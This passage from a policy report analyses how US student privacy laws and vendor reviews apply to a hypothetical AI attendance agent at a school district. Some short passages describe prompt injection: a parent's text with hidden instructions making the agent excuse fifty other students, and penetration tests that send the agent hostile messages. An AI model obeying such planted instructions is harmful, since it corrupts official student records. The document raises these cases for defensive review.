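Temporary data is harder to classify. In *Owasso Independent School District v. Falvo* (2002), the Supreme Court held that papers students grade for each other are not education records, at least until the teacher records the grades. The Court reasoned that the word "maintain" suggests records kept in a filing cabinet or "on a permanent secure database". If the agent calculates a risk score, uses it once and discards it, the district can reasonably argue that nobody maintained it. The argument is weaker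 for a log that the vendor deletes after 90 days. *Owasso* was a narrow decision about classroom grading, so it doesn't settle either case.

FERPA exempts notes that staff keep in their sole possession as a personal memory aid. The district could not easily claim this exemption for the agent's notes, because they are stored on a company's servers, where vendor staff or administrators can open them.

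In a March 2025 letter, the Department told education agencies that, apart from the statutory exceptions, everything an institution maintains about a student is an education record that parents may inspect. The letter was about schools that kept plans on students' gender identity outside the "official student record". The same reasoning would apply to an agent's conversations if the district kept them only in the vendor's dashboard. Guidance doesn't bind courts, but the Department decides which complaints to pursue, so a district would be safest treating stored messages, inferences and student-level logs as education records from the start.

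### Inspecting and correcting what the agent did

A parent who asks to see a child's records must get access within a reasonable time, which can be no longer than 45 days. The regulations do not distinguish between entries made by people and entries made by software. The privacy officer should therefore find out before launch whether the vendor can export one student's messages and log entries. A conversation in which a parent discusses two siblings needs no editing, but a batch log covering 300 students does, because parents may see only the information about their own children.

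Automatic deletion could also cause a problem, because the district may not destroy a record while a request to inspect it is outstanding. If the vendor deletes conversations after 30 days and a parent asks to inspect one on day 25, someone has to stop the deletion, and the district should know in advance how to do so.

Districts must also answer reasonable requests to explain and interpret records. If a parent asks why Tuesday's absence became excused, the district could show the text that prompted the change. It is unclear whether the district would also have to explain why the model treated the text as true, because the regulation refers to explaining the record, which may not include the reasoning behind it.

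Parents who think a record is inaccurate, misleading or a violation of the student's privacy rights may ask the district to amend it. The district must decide within a reasonable time and, if it refuses, tell the parent about the right to a hearing. Someone with no direct interest in the outcome must run the hearing. The decision must rest only on the evidence presented, which is a good reason to keep a reliable audit log. A parent who loses may add a statement to the record, and the district must include it whenever it discloses the disputed part.

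A parent could dispute a record in an ordinary text conversation with an attendance agent. Suppose the agent reports an absence and a father replies, "That's wrong, she was in school." Under section 99.20, a parent only has to "ask" for an amendment. Each district sets its own procedure for requests and describes it in the annual notice, so a text might not count in a district that requires a letter to the principal. In a district without that requirement, the father could argue that he had made a formal request. If the agent thanked him but didn't change the attendance code, staff might not know that the district owed him a decision. Sending these replies to a clerk would solve most of the problem.

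The duty to include the parent's statement raises a different problem. If the agent later texts the family that their daughter has six absences, and one of those is disputed, the rule, read literally, would require the district to include the statement with the text. A clerk might remember the dispute, but an agent that reads only the attendance table would have no record of it.

### COPPA and PPRA

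COPPA applies to companies, not directly to school districts, but K-12 Dive notes that it can affect how districts deal with vendors. A company generally needs a parent's consent before collecting personal information online from a child under 13. Under long-standing guidance from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces COPPA, a school may give that consent for parents if the company uses the data only for educational purposes. For example, a school could consent to a reading app collecting second graders' data for lessons, but not to the company using that data for advertising.

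In 2024 the FTC proposed to write this exception into the COPPA rule. IAPP's *A View from DC* explains that the proposal would also have required contracts between schools and vendors to include specific duties that put schools in control of the data. The final amendments in the FTC's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025), published on April 22, left these provisions out. The FTC did not want to conflict with changes to FERPA that the Education Department had said in fall 2024 it planned to propose.

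School consent therefore still rests on guidance. The FTC indicated that it would keep enforcing COPPA in education technology under that guidance, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Children's Online Privacy in 2025* (2025). Districts can work with this, but they lack the standard contract duties that the proposal would have created.

The amendments generally require companies to get a parent's consent before using children's data for targeted advertising or disclosing it to third parties. The rule doesn't require separate consent for a disclosure that is integral to the service, which probably covers sending a child's question to the model that answers it. The FTC does not consider disclosures for training AI to be integral. Companies had until April 22, 2026 to comply with most of the changes.

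COPPA probably has little effect on the attendance agent because the agent gets its information from school records and adults. A student under 13 might answer on a parent's phone, but the service isn't aimed at children, and the vendor usually wouldn't know that a child had replied. That would change if the district had the agent text students directly.

The Protection of Pupil Rights Amendment (PPRA) requires parental consent for a student to take part in "a survey, analysis, or evaluation" that reveals certain information about the student or family, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) and Its Exceptions*. The protected subjects include religion, family income and mental health problems. PPRA also gives parents the right to inspect some surveys and opt their children out of some activities.

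An agent that asks a mother why her son missed school is probably not conducting a student survey under the Protection of Pupil Rights Amendment (PPRA). The law is more likely to apply if the agent texts the son to ask whether anxiety kept him home. The agent could also infer this from his messages without asking. PPRA's wording doesn't make clear whether such an inference is an "analysis," so that is a question for the district's lawyer. Turning off questions and inferences about protected subjects would be simpler.

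### Federal guidance on AI

The Education Department does not appear to have issued FERPA guidance on AI agents in 2025 or 2026. Its main documents on AI in that period concern grants. In a July 2025 letter, the department explained how schools could spend federal grant money on AI and told them to comply with privacy law.

In April 2026 the Department finalized a priority on AI in education, which it can attach to grant competitions. Bailey (2026), in *The US Department of Education Just Finalized Its AI in Education Priority*, stresses that the priority is not a regulation, a mandate or a new program. A grant could pay for an attendance agent, but it would not change the FERPA tests.

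In its July 2026 agenda, the Department planned to propose new FERPA rules in September on the definition of education records, disclosures to vendors, complaints and enforcement, according to Nixon Peabody's *Department of Education sets 2026 higher ed rule agenda* (2026). The law firm warns that the dates in these agendas are often aspirational, and no proposal seems to have appeared by early December. Its summary doesn't mention AI, but a clearer definition of education records could settle whether an agent's logs count, and rules on vendors could settle what direct control requires.

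The Senate HELP Committee's *Learning Innovation and Family Empowerment (LIFE) with AI Act* summarizes a bill to protect student data, give parents clearer notice and ways to consent, and help schools buy education technology. In written testimony to a House committee, Venzke urged members to support the work that states and schools are already doing on AI. Both are proposals, so neither gives the privacy officer a rule to apply now.

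FERPA doesn't require a district to review an AI tool before using it. Clarke (2026), in a law journal commentary, contrasts this with the European Union's AI Act, which requires a pre-deployment assessment of educational AI that it classifies as high-risk. Skipping a test of what an agent does isn't in itself a FERPA violation, though giving the agent the wrong records can be.

### Who can enforce the law

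The Education Department's Student Privacy Policy Office handles FERPA complaints. If the office finds that a district's policy or practice violated the law, it tells the district what to fix and gives it a reasonable time to do so. If the district still doesn't comply, the Secretary of Education can withhold federal education payments, seek a cease-and-desist order or end the district's eligibility for funds. The Justice Department can also sue, as it did to stop Miami University in Ohio from releasing student records. A federal appeals court upheld the resulting order in 2002.

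The focus on policy or practice could matter more for agents than for clerks. A clerk who calls a wrong number once has made a mistake, but an agent that the district set up to text every emergency contact about every absence, each morning, looks much more like a practice. This argument is not settled law, but it gives the district a reason to check the contact settings before launch.

Vendors face a narrower set of consequences. If the office finds that a vendor improperly redisclosed student information, it first gives the vendor steps to take and time to comply, according to FindLaw's *What are the responsibilities of the Office in the enforcement process?* Under the regulations, the vendor can also be barred from that district's records for at least five years. The ban applies to improper redisclosure, so it would not cover an agent that fills a database with wrong absence codes but rediscloses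 nothing.

The FTC can act against companies under COPPA and general consumer protection law, as it did against Illuminate Education over student data security. It has no comparable COPPA power over the district.

Parents cannot sue a district for violating FERPA. In *Gonzaga University v. Doe* (2002), a student tried to enforce FERPA through Section 1983, a federal law that lets people sue state and local officials for violating their federal rights. The Supreme Court ruled that Congress had not unambiguously created a right that individuals could enforce this way. A parent whose child has a false absence record can ask the district to amend it, complain to the Department of Education, or look for a claim under another law.

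A House bill, the Parental Rights Relief Act, would let parents sue under FERPA, but the Congressional Research Service notes that they might still have to show a concrete injury. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court held that thousands of people could not sue over misleading credit files that TransUnion had not given to other businesses. Parents might likewise be unable to sue over a false absence code that nobody outside the school had seen. A truancy notice based on that code would be stronger evidence of harm.

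Recent federal enforcement has concentrated on parents' access to records, especially records about gender identity. In 2025 the Department of Education opened its first statewide FERPA investigations, into California and Washington. It found California's education department in violation in January 2026 and made similar findings against four Kansas districts in April. The NEA (2026), a teachers' union, objected that the Kansas findings came from an advocacy group's complaints rather than a parent's request for records. It added that a court had temporarily blocked the Department from withholding funds in California over similar claims.

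The pressure on districts has grown since then. The Justice Department (2026) sued Kansas City, Kansas Public Schools on September 1 over what it called secret gender transitions. Two weeks later, it gave Ann Arbor's schools 14 days to comply with FERPA and PPRA or risk losing federal money (McClallen, 2026, *Feds give Ann Arbor Schools 14 days*). On December 2, the department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that schools cannot use FERPA to withhold information about a child's gender identity from parents. The opinion isn't binding, but it signals the position the department will take in court (Lumpkin, 2026, *Justice Department says schools must share gender identity records with parents*).

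A dispute over a college voting study is more relevant to vendors. In a February 2026 letter, the Department of Education (2026) warned college presidents that using that year's data from the study could put them at risk of violating FERPA. The department objected to how the study combined student data from different sources and read the exception for research studies narrowly. The attendance agent relies on a different exception, but the letter shows that a vendor's assurance of compliance may not protect the institution that uses its product.

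None of these cases concerned an AI agent, and the federal government's priorities could change. For now, the hypothetical district probably faces more federal risk from refusing a parent's request for the agent's messages than from a few wrong absence codes, although the codes could do more harm to students.

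## Adding the requirements of state law

FERPA largely determines whether the district may give the attendance vendor its student records. State law can also specify what the contract must contain, what the district must publish and how quickly the vendor must report a breach. These duties vary a lot by state, so the privacy officer's tasks would depend on where the invented district was.

### Rules for vendors and rules for contracts

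Some state privacy laws bind vendors directly, while others require districts to include certain terms in their contracts. California has both kinds, as School Data Leadership's *California student data privacy laws* explains.

A California law usually called SOPIPA forbids vendors to sell student information, use it to target advertising, or build profiles of students for purposes unrelated to school. Vendors may disclose the data only for certain reasons. They must protect it, and they must delete it when a school asks. These rules apply whatever the contract says, which helps a district if its only reviewer misses a clause.

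SOPIPA has a large gap for AI agents, though. Under the text in Counsel Stack's *§ 22584*, it applies only if the vendor knows that schools are the main users and designed and marketed the service for them. General-audience services are exempt. The law would therefore cover the attendance agent, but probably not a general-purpose agent that a clerk set up to do the same job. A teacher edition of a general chatbot is harder to classify, because the company markets it to schools but may run it on much the same software as its other products.

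Contract laws can cover some of these companies. New York's applies to any company that receives student data under a written agreement to provide services to a district, regardless of who else uses its product. But these laws depend on someone at the district making such an agreement, and a clerk who signs up for a free agent usually won't make one.

### What California, New York and Illinois require

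Section 49073.1 of California's Education Code lets a district hire a vendor to manage pupil records digitally if the school board has a policy allowing it. Eduverse's *Required contract terms for pupil records* reproduces the nine terms the contract must contain. The district keeps ownership and control of the records, and the vendor may use them only as the contract allows and never for targeted advertising. The contract must describe the vendor's security measures, how parents can review and correct records, how they will hear about an unauthorized disclosure, and how both sides will comply with FERPA. The vendor must certify that it won't keep the records after the contract ends. The remaining term, on how students keep their own work, wouldn't matter for attendance.

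The section sets no deadline for reporting a breach and no technical security standard. Its main penalty is that a contract without the required terms becomes void if the party at fault doesn't fix it after notice and a reasonable opportunity. All parties must then return the records to the district. SOPIPA's main section has no fine of its own either, so enforcement falls mostly to public prosecutors using California's general law on unfair business practices. A 2025 draft of AB 1159, summarized by LegiPlex, would let students sue a vendor whose violation harmed them. The bill was still a proposal in May 2026.

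**New York.** Education Law 2-d requires much more paperwork. Every district must publish a parents' bill of rights on data privacy and include it in each contract that involves student data. The statute, which the New York State Senate publishes as *Unauthorized release of personally identifiable information*, also requires the district to write a supplement for each contract. For the attendance agent, the supplement would explain what the vendor may use the data for, how it will hold subcontractors to the same protections, where it will store the data, what happens to the data when the contract ends, and how parents can challenge the data's accuracy.

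The vendor must sign the bill of rights and provide a data security and privacy plan. State regulations require the plan to cover staff training, subcontractors and incident handling (Justia, *New York Codes, Rules and Regulations*). Vendors must also encrypt the data and follow practices that align with the NIST Cybersecurity Framework, a federal guide to managing security risks (*Third Party Contractors*). *Proposed Amendment of Sections 121.1, 121.4, and 121.5 of the Regulations* (Morton-Bentley, 2025) would replace version 1.1 of the framework with version 2.0 and require districts to update their own policies to match by September 1, 2026.

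A vendor that discovers a breach has seven calendar days to tell the district (Justia, *Reports and Notifications of Breach and Unauthorized Release*). The district then has 10 days to tell the state's chief privacy officer (Afton Central School District, *Incident Reporting and Notification*) and up to 60 days to tell parents (NYSSBA, *New state reporting requirements on cybersecurity incidents in effect*, 2025).

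A vendor that fails to report a breach faces a penalty of $5,000 or up to $10 for each person whose data it released, whichever is greater, subject to a cap in another law. If the attendance vendor failed to report a release of all 12,000 students' data, it could owe up to $120,000. The chief privacy officer can also bar a vendor from the district's data for up to five years, or from every district's data in the state if the vendor acted knowingly or recklessly. Parents can complain to the state, but the law gives them no right to sue the district.

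**Illinois.** The Student Online Personal Protection Act (SOPPA) combines both designs. Its rules for vendors resemble California's, including the exemption for general-audience services. Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 101-0516* added the contract rules, in effect since July 2021. Before any student data moves, the district and vendor need a written agreement with six terms:

- the types of data the vendor will receive
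- the product or service it will provide
- a statement that it is acting as a school official under FERPA
- how the two sides will divide the costs of a breach
- when the vendor must delete or return the data
- a statement that the district must publish the agreement

The school official statement repeats FERPA's phrase "direct control". The vendor would therefore promise to be under the district's control, but the contract would not have to specify what that means for an agent's decisions.

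In Illinois, someone can accept an agreement by clicking a button, but the district must have a policy on which employees may enter into agreements, and an agreement that violates the Act is void. The Illinois General Assembly's *School duties* requires the district to post each agreement on its website within 10 business days, along with the vendor's list of subcontractors. The vendor must report a breach within 30 days of determining that it occurred, and the district then has 30 days to tell parents. The state attorney general enforces the Act under consumer protection law.

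The table shows what the privacy officer would have to do or check before launching the attendance agent in each state.

| Task | California | New York | Illinois | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | Include the nine terms | Include the signed bill of rights and the vendor's security plan | Include the six terms and have an authorized employee sign | Data |
| Publication | None under section 49073.1 | Publish the bill of rights with the contract supplement | Prepare to post the agreement and subcontractor list | Data |
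| Security | Describe the vendor's measures | Check encryption and alignment with the NIST framework | Require measures that meet or exceed industry standards | Data, including some unauthorized changes to it |
| Vendor's breach notice | Describe how parents will hear; no fixed deadline | 7 days | 30 days | Data |
| Wrong records | Describe how parents can correct them | Explain how parents can challenge them | Post the correction procedure | Data, including a wrong absence code |
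| Agent's decisions and messages | No specific rule | No specific rule | No specific rule | Actions |

### How far the privacy laws reach an agent's actions

A false excuse texted from a parent's phone wouldn't trigger the breach rules in New York or Illinois, because nobody has acquired data they shouldn't have. New York's rules cover the unauthorized release of data, and Illinois defines a breach as someone acquiring data without authorization.

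The security duties come closer to covering an agent's wrongful changes to records. California and Illinois require vendors to protect student information from unauthorized modification as well as disclosure, and New York requires them to protect its "integrity". If a parent's text contained hidden instructions that made the agent excuse fifty other students, a lawyer could reasonably call the changes unauthorized. An ordinary error, in which the agent wrongly marks an absence as excused, is harder to fit under these duties because the district gave the agent permission to change absence codes. New York's duty also covers only information in the vendor's custody, and the absence code is stored in the district's student information system.

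Correction rights do apply to a wrong code, however it was entered. Illinois adds a deadline to the general right under FERPA. Once a school determines that a record it holds is inaccurate, it must correct the record and confirm the correction to the parent within 90 days of the request. For records that the vendor holds, the 90 days start when the vendor gets notice of the correction. These rights would help a family whose child the agent had wrongly marked as unexcused, but they would do little about the false excuse, because the parent wouldn't know there was anything to correct.

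Colorado's wording fits agents better. The Colorado Department of Education's *Confidentiality, Privacy, and Security Addendum*, a contract form, defines an "incident" to include accidental events that cause the unauthorized modification of information. The vendor must report an incident involving student data within one day and then has 10 days to present its analysis of the cause and a plan to prevent a repeat. A district could use this clause if an agent changed codes it wasn't supposed to touch. The district would still have to write down which changes it had authorized, or the vendor could argue that the district had authorized all of them.

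### State AI laws of 2025 and 2026

States have been passing AI laws for schools quickly, though the totals depend on what is counted. In *AI in K-12 Education*, a brief for New Mexico legislators, Ortiz (2026) reports that 24 states had enacted AI-related education laws or resolutions since 2025. The same month, ExcelinEd's *State K-12 AI Policy in 2026* (2026) counted only eight states with enacted laws on AI use in schools. Much of the other state policy is guidance, which more than 35 states have published. According to MultiState, Ohio and Tennessee require districts to have AI policies but let them decide most of the content.

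No state education law seems to mention AI agents by name yet. The closest rules concern human review, and Oklahoma's SB 1734 is the clearest example among laws enacted this year. According to FutureEd's *Legislative Tracker* (2026), the law bars AI from being the primary basis for grading, discipline, placement or other high-stakes decisions. It also requires educators to direct the use of AI and keep a human in the loop. Oklahoma districts must adopt written policies before the 2027–28 school year.

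It isn't clear how this would apply to the attendance agent. Excusing one absence is probably not a high-stakes decision, and neither is choosing whom to text. But if the agent's codes led automatically to a truancy referral, a parent could fairly argue that AI was the main basis for it. The human-in-the-loop rule might apply more widely, but the law focuses on instruction, so a district could read it as excluding office software. An Oklahoma district could avoid both problems by having a clerk approve code changes, though this would take up some of the time the agent was supposed to save.

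Other laws enacted in 2026 mostly tell state agencies to write rules or advice that districts will then have to follow:

- **Idaho:** SB 1227 requires a state framework that covers privacy and procurement safeguards, and districts must adopt matching policies. It also prohibits AI from replacing human teachers, according to MultiState. An agent that does a clerk's job would not obviously violate that rule.
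- **Virginia:** HB 1186 funds pilots of AI in schools and requires state guidance on safe and ethical use. Districts must adopt policies aligned with it.
- **Maryland:** SB 720 requires the state to publish guidance and tools for evaluating AI products. Districts have 120 days from the release of the guidance to adopt their own policies, according to Cecil TV's *Maryland school districts face fall deadline to set AI policies*.

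Stricter proposals have had less success. South Carolina's H.B. 5253 would ban automated high-stakes decisions without meaningful human oversight and let parents sue. West Virginia's H.B. 5205 would stop AI from making such decisions on its own. Neither was law when FutureEd updated its tracker on June 10. In Washington State, a proposed amendment to SB 5956 would prohibit predictive "risk scores" for individual students. Its findings state that existing law doesn't expressly address automated decision systems in student discipline and surveillance. Such a ban could affect an attendance agent that ranked students by how likely they were to skip school, even if a person sent all the messages.

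Even a strict human-review rule would give the privacy officer little evidence about a product. ExcelinEd, an education policy group, found that most proposals don't require vendors to provide auditable records of user interactions or proof that they tested a tool for accuracy before students use it. The district would have to request both itself.

### One vendor in many states, one reviewer in the district

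A vendor that sells in all four states could simplify its work by meeting the strictest rule everywhere. If it reported every breach within a day, it would satisfy Colorado's contract form and beat the deadlines in New York and Illinois. This works less well for paperwork, because New York requires a signed bill of rights, Illinois requires a school official statement, and California requires a certification about deletion. Standard contracts handle these differences with a supplement for each state.

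The district follows only one state's law but must apply it to every vendor. Illinois districts, for example, must update their subcontractor lists twice a year. Suppose the invented district had agreements for 274 products, a tenth of the average number of apps that Lightspeed found per district. At ten minutes per list, each update would take the privacy officer about 46 hours. That work would not include testing what the attendance agent does when a parent replies in Spanish or disputes an absence.

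### Whether the state should do the vetting

It seems sensible for the state to ask a vendor about encryption once, rather than have hundreds of districts ask the same questions. Kim Whitman, who co-leads the advocacy group Smartphone Free Childhood US, argues that a district's IT director shouldn't have to check whether products are safe, effective and legal, because "it would be impossible for them to do it". She doesn't want companies to vet themselves either. *Screen Time Concerns Lead to Backlash Against Edtech Vetting Process* (Coffey, 2026) reports that districts often rely on vendors' own data about safety and effectiveness.

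The Federation of American Scientists' *Establishing AI Procurement Guardrails for Student Safety* (2026) proposes that states set purchasing rules for AI, require impact assessments for high-risk systems, and run programs to hold vendors accountable. The memo lists attendance monitoring among the areas AI already influences. An assessment could identify whom an agent's mistakes would affect, which would be more useful to the privacy officer than another list of data fields.

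Vermont came closest to full state vetting. As introduced, Vermont General Assembly's *H.650* (2026) would have had the secretary of state certify educational products and publish a list, which could include products that failed certification. Lawmakers later dropped certification. They also dropped a proposed two-year moratorium on AI chatbots in schools, according to DRM's *Data Privacy, Technology and AI*. They kept a registry, which became part of a data broker law that the governor signed on June 16, 2026, according to IAPP's *Vermont becomes 23rd state to enact consumer privacy law*.

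The registry provisions took effect on July 1. Vendors must disclose their products, privacy policies and school customers, and report on their compliance with student privacy laws. This could save a reviewer some searching, but the state doesn't endorse the products listed. The law covers only products "used for teaching and learning", so a vendor may not have to register an attendance agent that clerks use.

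Maryland's SB 720 also began with a certification plan, in which a university would have helped the state evaluate AI tools. An earlier bill, from 2025, would have gone further by having the state keep an annual list of AI tools approved for schools. The Maryland General Assembly's *Amendments to Senate Bill 720* replaced the university's role with a state rubric and other tools to help districts do their own evaluations. Under the version that became law, districts still evaluate AI tools themselves, with state guidance on how to do it.

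Opponents of state control worry about cost and losing useful products. The Software and Information Industry Association, which represents vendors, told Rhode Island lawmakers in March that the state's Safe School Technology Act would impose "massive unfunded administrative burdens on local schools". The association has an interest in fewer rules, but a district with one reviewer has reason to take the complaint seriously. The bill passed the House in April and was in a Senate committee in early May. By then it focused on limiting vendors' access to device cameras, microphones and location data. Keith Krueger, who heads CoSN, said of the recent proposals that some well-meaning policymakers were moving too fast to think through the implications.

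A better argument for local choice is that much of an agent's risk depends on local settings. A state reviewer could check the attendance vendor's encryption and subprocessors and test whether its agent resists malicious instructions, but couldn't know that one district keeps custody orders on paper, or that its absence code for "excused" also stops truancy letters. Two districts could buy the same certified agent and give it very different permissions. Certification could also go out of date when the vendor changed the AI model or added a new action.

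States and districts could share the work of review. A state could do the checks that are the same for every district and supply contract language, as Alabama has begun to do with a model clause restricting vendors' use of data. ExcelinEd recommends more state support of this kind, including libraries of approved tools. The invented district's privacy officer could use the time saved to check the agent's permissions and what it does with parents' replies. The district would have to check these even if the state had approved the product.

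## Listing what the agent can do and checking the vendor's claims

The review of an agent needs a list of its actions in addition to the usual list of student data. For each action, the reviewer records which system it uses, whom it affects, whether the district can undo it, and whether a person approves it first. The list below shows the attendance agent's actions under the vendor's proposed setup.

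| Action | System it touches | Whom it affects | Can the district undo it? | Does a person approve it first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses which families to contact | Student information system (reads only) | The families it contacts and the ones it skips | Partly; staff can call a skipped family later, if they notice | No |
| Sends a text or email about an absence | Messaging service | The guardian, or whoever has the phone | No; staff can only send a correction | No |
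| Answers a parent's reply | Messaging service | The guardian, or whoever has the phone | No; staff can only send a correction | No |
| Changes an absence code | Student information system | The student, and anyone who relies on the attendance record | Yes, if the system keeps the old code, but a truancy letter may already have gone out | No |

Changing a code is probably the easiest item to reverse because a clerk can restore the old one, although it looks like the most serious because it alters an official record. The district cannot undo the disclosure if a text tells the wrong adult which school a child attends.

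The first row is easy to leave out because skipping a family produces nothing to review. If the agent skipped every family whose record lists no preferred language, those families would get no messages, and they would be unlikely to complain because they wouldn't know the messages existed.

The list should cover everything the product can do, including functions the district plans to keep disabled. The permission scope of each connector is a better source than sales material, which describes what the agent is for. If the account that edits absence codes can also edit grades, the list should include "edits grades", even if the vendor never mentions it. The abilities of general-purpose agents are harder to list specifically. An agent with access to a clerk's email could send almost anything to anyone, so the reviewer can only write "sends any email as the clerk". That entry is vague, but such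 broad access is a good reason to examine the product closely.

### How deep the review should go

One privacy officer can't investigate every product to the same depth, so the officer also has to use the list to sort products by how much review they need. A simple rule would rely mostly on the last two columns. If a product sends nothing and changes nothing, the ordinary data review is enough. If a person approves each action, or if the actions stay inside the district and staff can easily reverse them, the officer should also check the product's permissions. A product that contacts families or changes official records without approval needs a full review, with evidence for each action and a live test before launch. The attendance agent needs a full review because of three of its four actions.

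The number of families the agent contacts also matters. If 6% of the invented district's students are absent on an ordinary day, the agent will contact about 720 families. A wrong setting could affect all of them before anyone notices, whereas a clerk who misreads a note affects only one. The rule also relies too heavily on the approval column, because a clerk with 300 code changes to approve before lunch may stop reading them.

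Published schemes for sorting AI by risk are based mostly on how much a decision matters. The GovAI Coalition's *AI Governance Handbook* (2025), a template for public agencies, gives purchasing staff three screening questions: Does the technology use data to provide predictions, recommendations, insights or decisions? Does it augment or replace human decision-making? Does the company's marketing use words like "personalized" or "adaptive"? One yes is enough to treat the product as an AI system, and systems with medium or high risk then need a full review. The attendance agent would get at least two yeses, but so would a dashboard that only shows a counselor which students may need help, and the questions don't distinguish between the two.

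Besides impact assessments, the Federation of American Scientists memo on school purchasing recommends prohibiting or strictly limiting predictive policing tools in schools. It also favors AI that supports decisions over AI that makes them. The attendance agent makes decisions, so the memo's reasoning would justify closer review, even though one absence is a small matter.

One of the memo's examples also shows a weakness in the action list. An AI camera system at a Baltimore County school mistook a bag of chips for a gun. The software only raised an alert, and people decided how to respond. A reviewer who thinks of alerts as mere information would put that camera in the lightest group, so the list has to count an alert as a message and record who receives it.

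*Supporting States in Balanced Approaches to AI in K-12 Education*, another proposal from the Federation of American Scientists, suggests a bill to help states and districts apply the federal AI Risk Management Framework. The framework asks an organization to work out how it will use a system, measure the risks and manage them, but lets the organization decide how much risk is acceptable. The agent's actions could easily come up during this process, but someone at the district would have to raise them.

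The clearest reference to actions is in a memo from OMB, the White House budget office, that applies to federal agencies and not to school districts. OMB tells agencies to follow minimum risk practices for "high-impact AI", and its reasoning covers AI that performs consequential actions as well as AI that makes decisions. A district could borrow the wording, but one wrongly excused absence wouldn't meet its high threshold, and 720 misdirected texts might not either.

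Ordinary purchasing rules help even less. According to the Federation of American Scientists, state and local buyers normally evaluate cost, vendor qualifications and legal compliance, and typically lack the capacity to assess an algorithm's risks.

### What the vendor's evidence proves

For a full review, the privacy officer would ask the attendance vendor for evidence. Much of the reply will be a standard packet the vendor sends to every district.

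| Evidence | What it proves | Who checks it | Does it cover what the agent does? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security questionnaire | What the vendor said about its own practices on that date | Usually nobody outside the vendor, unless the district follows up | Only if the district adds questions |
| Privacy policy | What the vendor promises in public | Regulators, usually after something goes wrong | Rarely |
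| Subprocessor list | Which other companies the vendor says handle the data | Usually nobody | No, though it may show who supplies the AI model |
| SOC 2 report | That the vendor's controls met set criteria, within the report's scope | An accounting firm that the vendor pays | Mostly no |
| Penetration test | Which weaknesses hired testers found in the time they had | A security firm, usually one the vendor pays | Only if the testers attacked the agent itself |
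| Model documentation | How the underlying model did in its developer's tests | The developer, sometimes with outside testers | Partly; it leaves out the vendor's own instructions and connectors |
| Ratings and seals | That the product or its policies met the rating body's criteria | The rating body | Rarely |

Districts can easily read too much into a SOC 2 report. An accounting firm examines the vendor's controls against criteria set by the American Institute of CPAs. A Type 1 report covers whether the controls were suitably designed on a particular date, while a Type 2 report covers whether they worked over a period, usually several months. Only the security criteria are required. A vendor can add "processing integrity", which covers whether the system's processing is complete, valid, accurate, timely and authorized. Those criteria are relevant to changes to attendance codes, but they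 test the vendor's controls, not the agent's judgment. An auditor could find that the agent handled every excuse as designed even if it had accepted one that a student sent from a parent's phone.

For a penetration test, the officer should ask what the testers were allowed to attack. A test of the vendor's login page doesn't show whether the agent resists prompt injection. A test that sent the agent hostile text messages and tried to make it excuse other students would be much more useful.

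Model documentation usually comes from the company that built the underlying model, which may not know about the attendance product. The documentation might report how often the model obeyed malicious instructions in a laboratory test, but the attendance vendor then adds its own instructions and a connector to the student information system, and either could change that result. If the vendor switches to another model, the documentation no longer applies.

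Outside ratings can save a reviewer time, mainly on privacy. 1EdTech, a standards organization, checks products' privacy policies against a rubric and separately certifies that products exchange data in standard formats. The format certification could show that a product writes a record in the correct format, but the record's contents could still be wrong. iKeepSafe reviews a vendor's documents and practices against FERPA, COPPA or certain state laws and awards a badge, which the vendor pays for. The EdTech Index, from the educators' association ISTE+ASCD, is a directory that collects badges from other organizations, so a listing doesn't mean the product has passed an additional test.

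Common Sense, a nonprofit that reviews media and technology for families, also rates privacy policies. It has also tested the responses of some AI products, including assistants for teachers. Its ratings are the only ones of the four that examine AI behavior in any depth, but they deal more with what an assistant tells its user than with what an agent changes in another system.

The district therefore has to ask about the agent's actions itself. The Southern Regional Education Board's *AI Procurement Questions* suggests asking vendors to disclose their AI's capabilities and limitations. A vendor could answer that with a paragraph about how advanced its model is. More specific questions are harder to dodge. For example, the officer could ask what share of the agent's code changes school staff later reversed, and what the agent does with a reply it can't interpret. The first question requires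 a number from real use, and if the vendor has never counted, that is also useful to know.

### Research on vendors' documents

Public documents contain much less information about AI than about data collection. *We'll Fix It Later* (Nair and Greenstadt, 2026) scored 48 education platforms, 18 of them for US K-12 schools. Two people scored each platform from 0 to 2 on each of five subjects: data collection, sharing with third parties, children's consent, AI and automated decisions, and accountability for breaches. They used only documents within a click or two of the platform's homepage.

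The platforms averaged 1.81 for describing the data they collect and 0.90 for AI, the lowest of the five scores. A third (16 of 48) had visible AI features but no meaningful disclosure about AI. On accountability, 73% got the middle score, typically because they gave a generic email address or used vague language about breaches.

The US K-12 platforms scored highest overall, at 7.47 out of 10, compared with 5.50 for US higher and adult education. They scored significantly higher on children's consent, where federal law sets specific requirements, but had no comparable lead on AI or accountability. Nair and Greenstadt infer that regulation improves the practices it specifically covers. The scores are consistent with this inference but can't prove it, because K-12 platforms differ from the others in many ways. If the inference is right, districts will learn little about what agents do until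 districts or regulators demand that information.

The scores need some caution because the sample wasn't random, and the two scorers agreed less often on AI and accountability than on the other subjects. A zero means that the easily found pages had nothing on the subject, and a vendor may give its customers more under contract. Nair and Greenstadt suggest that schools use the five subjects to compare products quickly, which seems reasonable for privacy. But none of the five covers the actions a product can take, so a product could score 10 out of 10 and still take unwanted actions, such as texting every family in the district overnight.

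The same study included interviews with 12 people from US and Indian startups, nonprofits, research groups and school districts. The researchers treat the findings as exploratory because they had contacted about 100 people, and confidentiality or compliance rules kept three willing practitioners from taking part. All 12 interviewees recognized that privacy mattered, but their organizations put it off. The co-founder of a former startup recalled that security was going to be "a second base layer", added once the pilots were running. The pilots mostly produced feedback on usability, so a reviewer should be careful about treating a pilot school's satisfaction as evidence that the attendance agent is safe.

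An older study of higher education describes the problem from the buyer's side. For *Trust, Because You Can't Verify*, Kelso, Soneji and colleagues (2024) interviewed 13 technology leaders at seven US universities between August 2023 and April 2024. The universities could see almost nothing of vendors' security, so they relied on questionnaires the vendors filled in about themselves. They knew even less about the vendors' own suppliers. When a contract ended, the best proof of deletion they could get was a written statement from the vendor. Some small vendors and departmental purchases bypassed the assessment.

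Those interviews covered universities, not school districts, and predate the agents that schools can now get. But the participants included chief information security officers, a position many districts don't have, so districts probably can't verify more than the universities could.

An agent's actions may be easier to verify than a vendor's promises about data. The invented district can check in its own student information system whether the agent changed the right code, but it can't search the vendor's servers to see whether a file has been deleted.

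### What districts demand, and who has time to check

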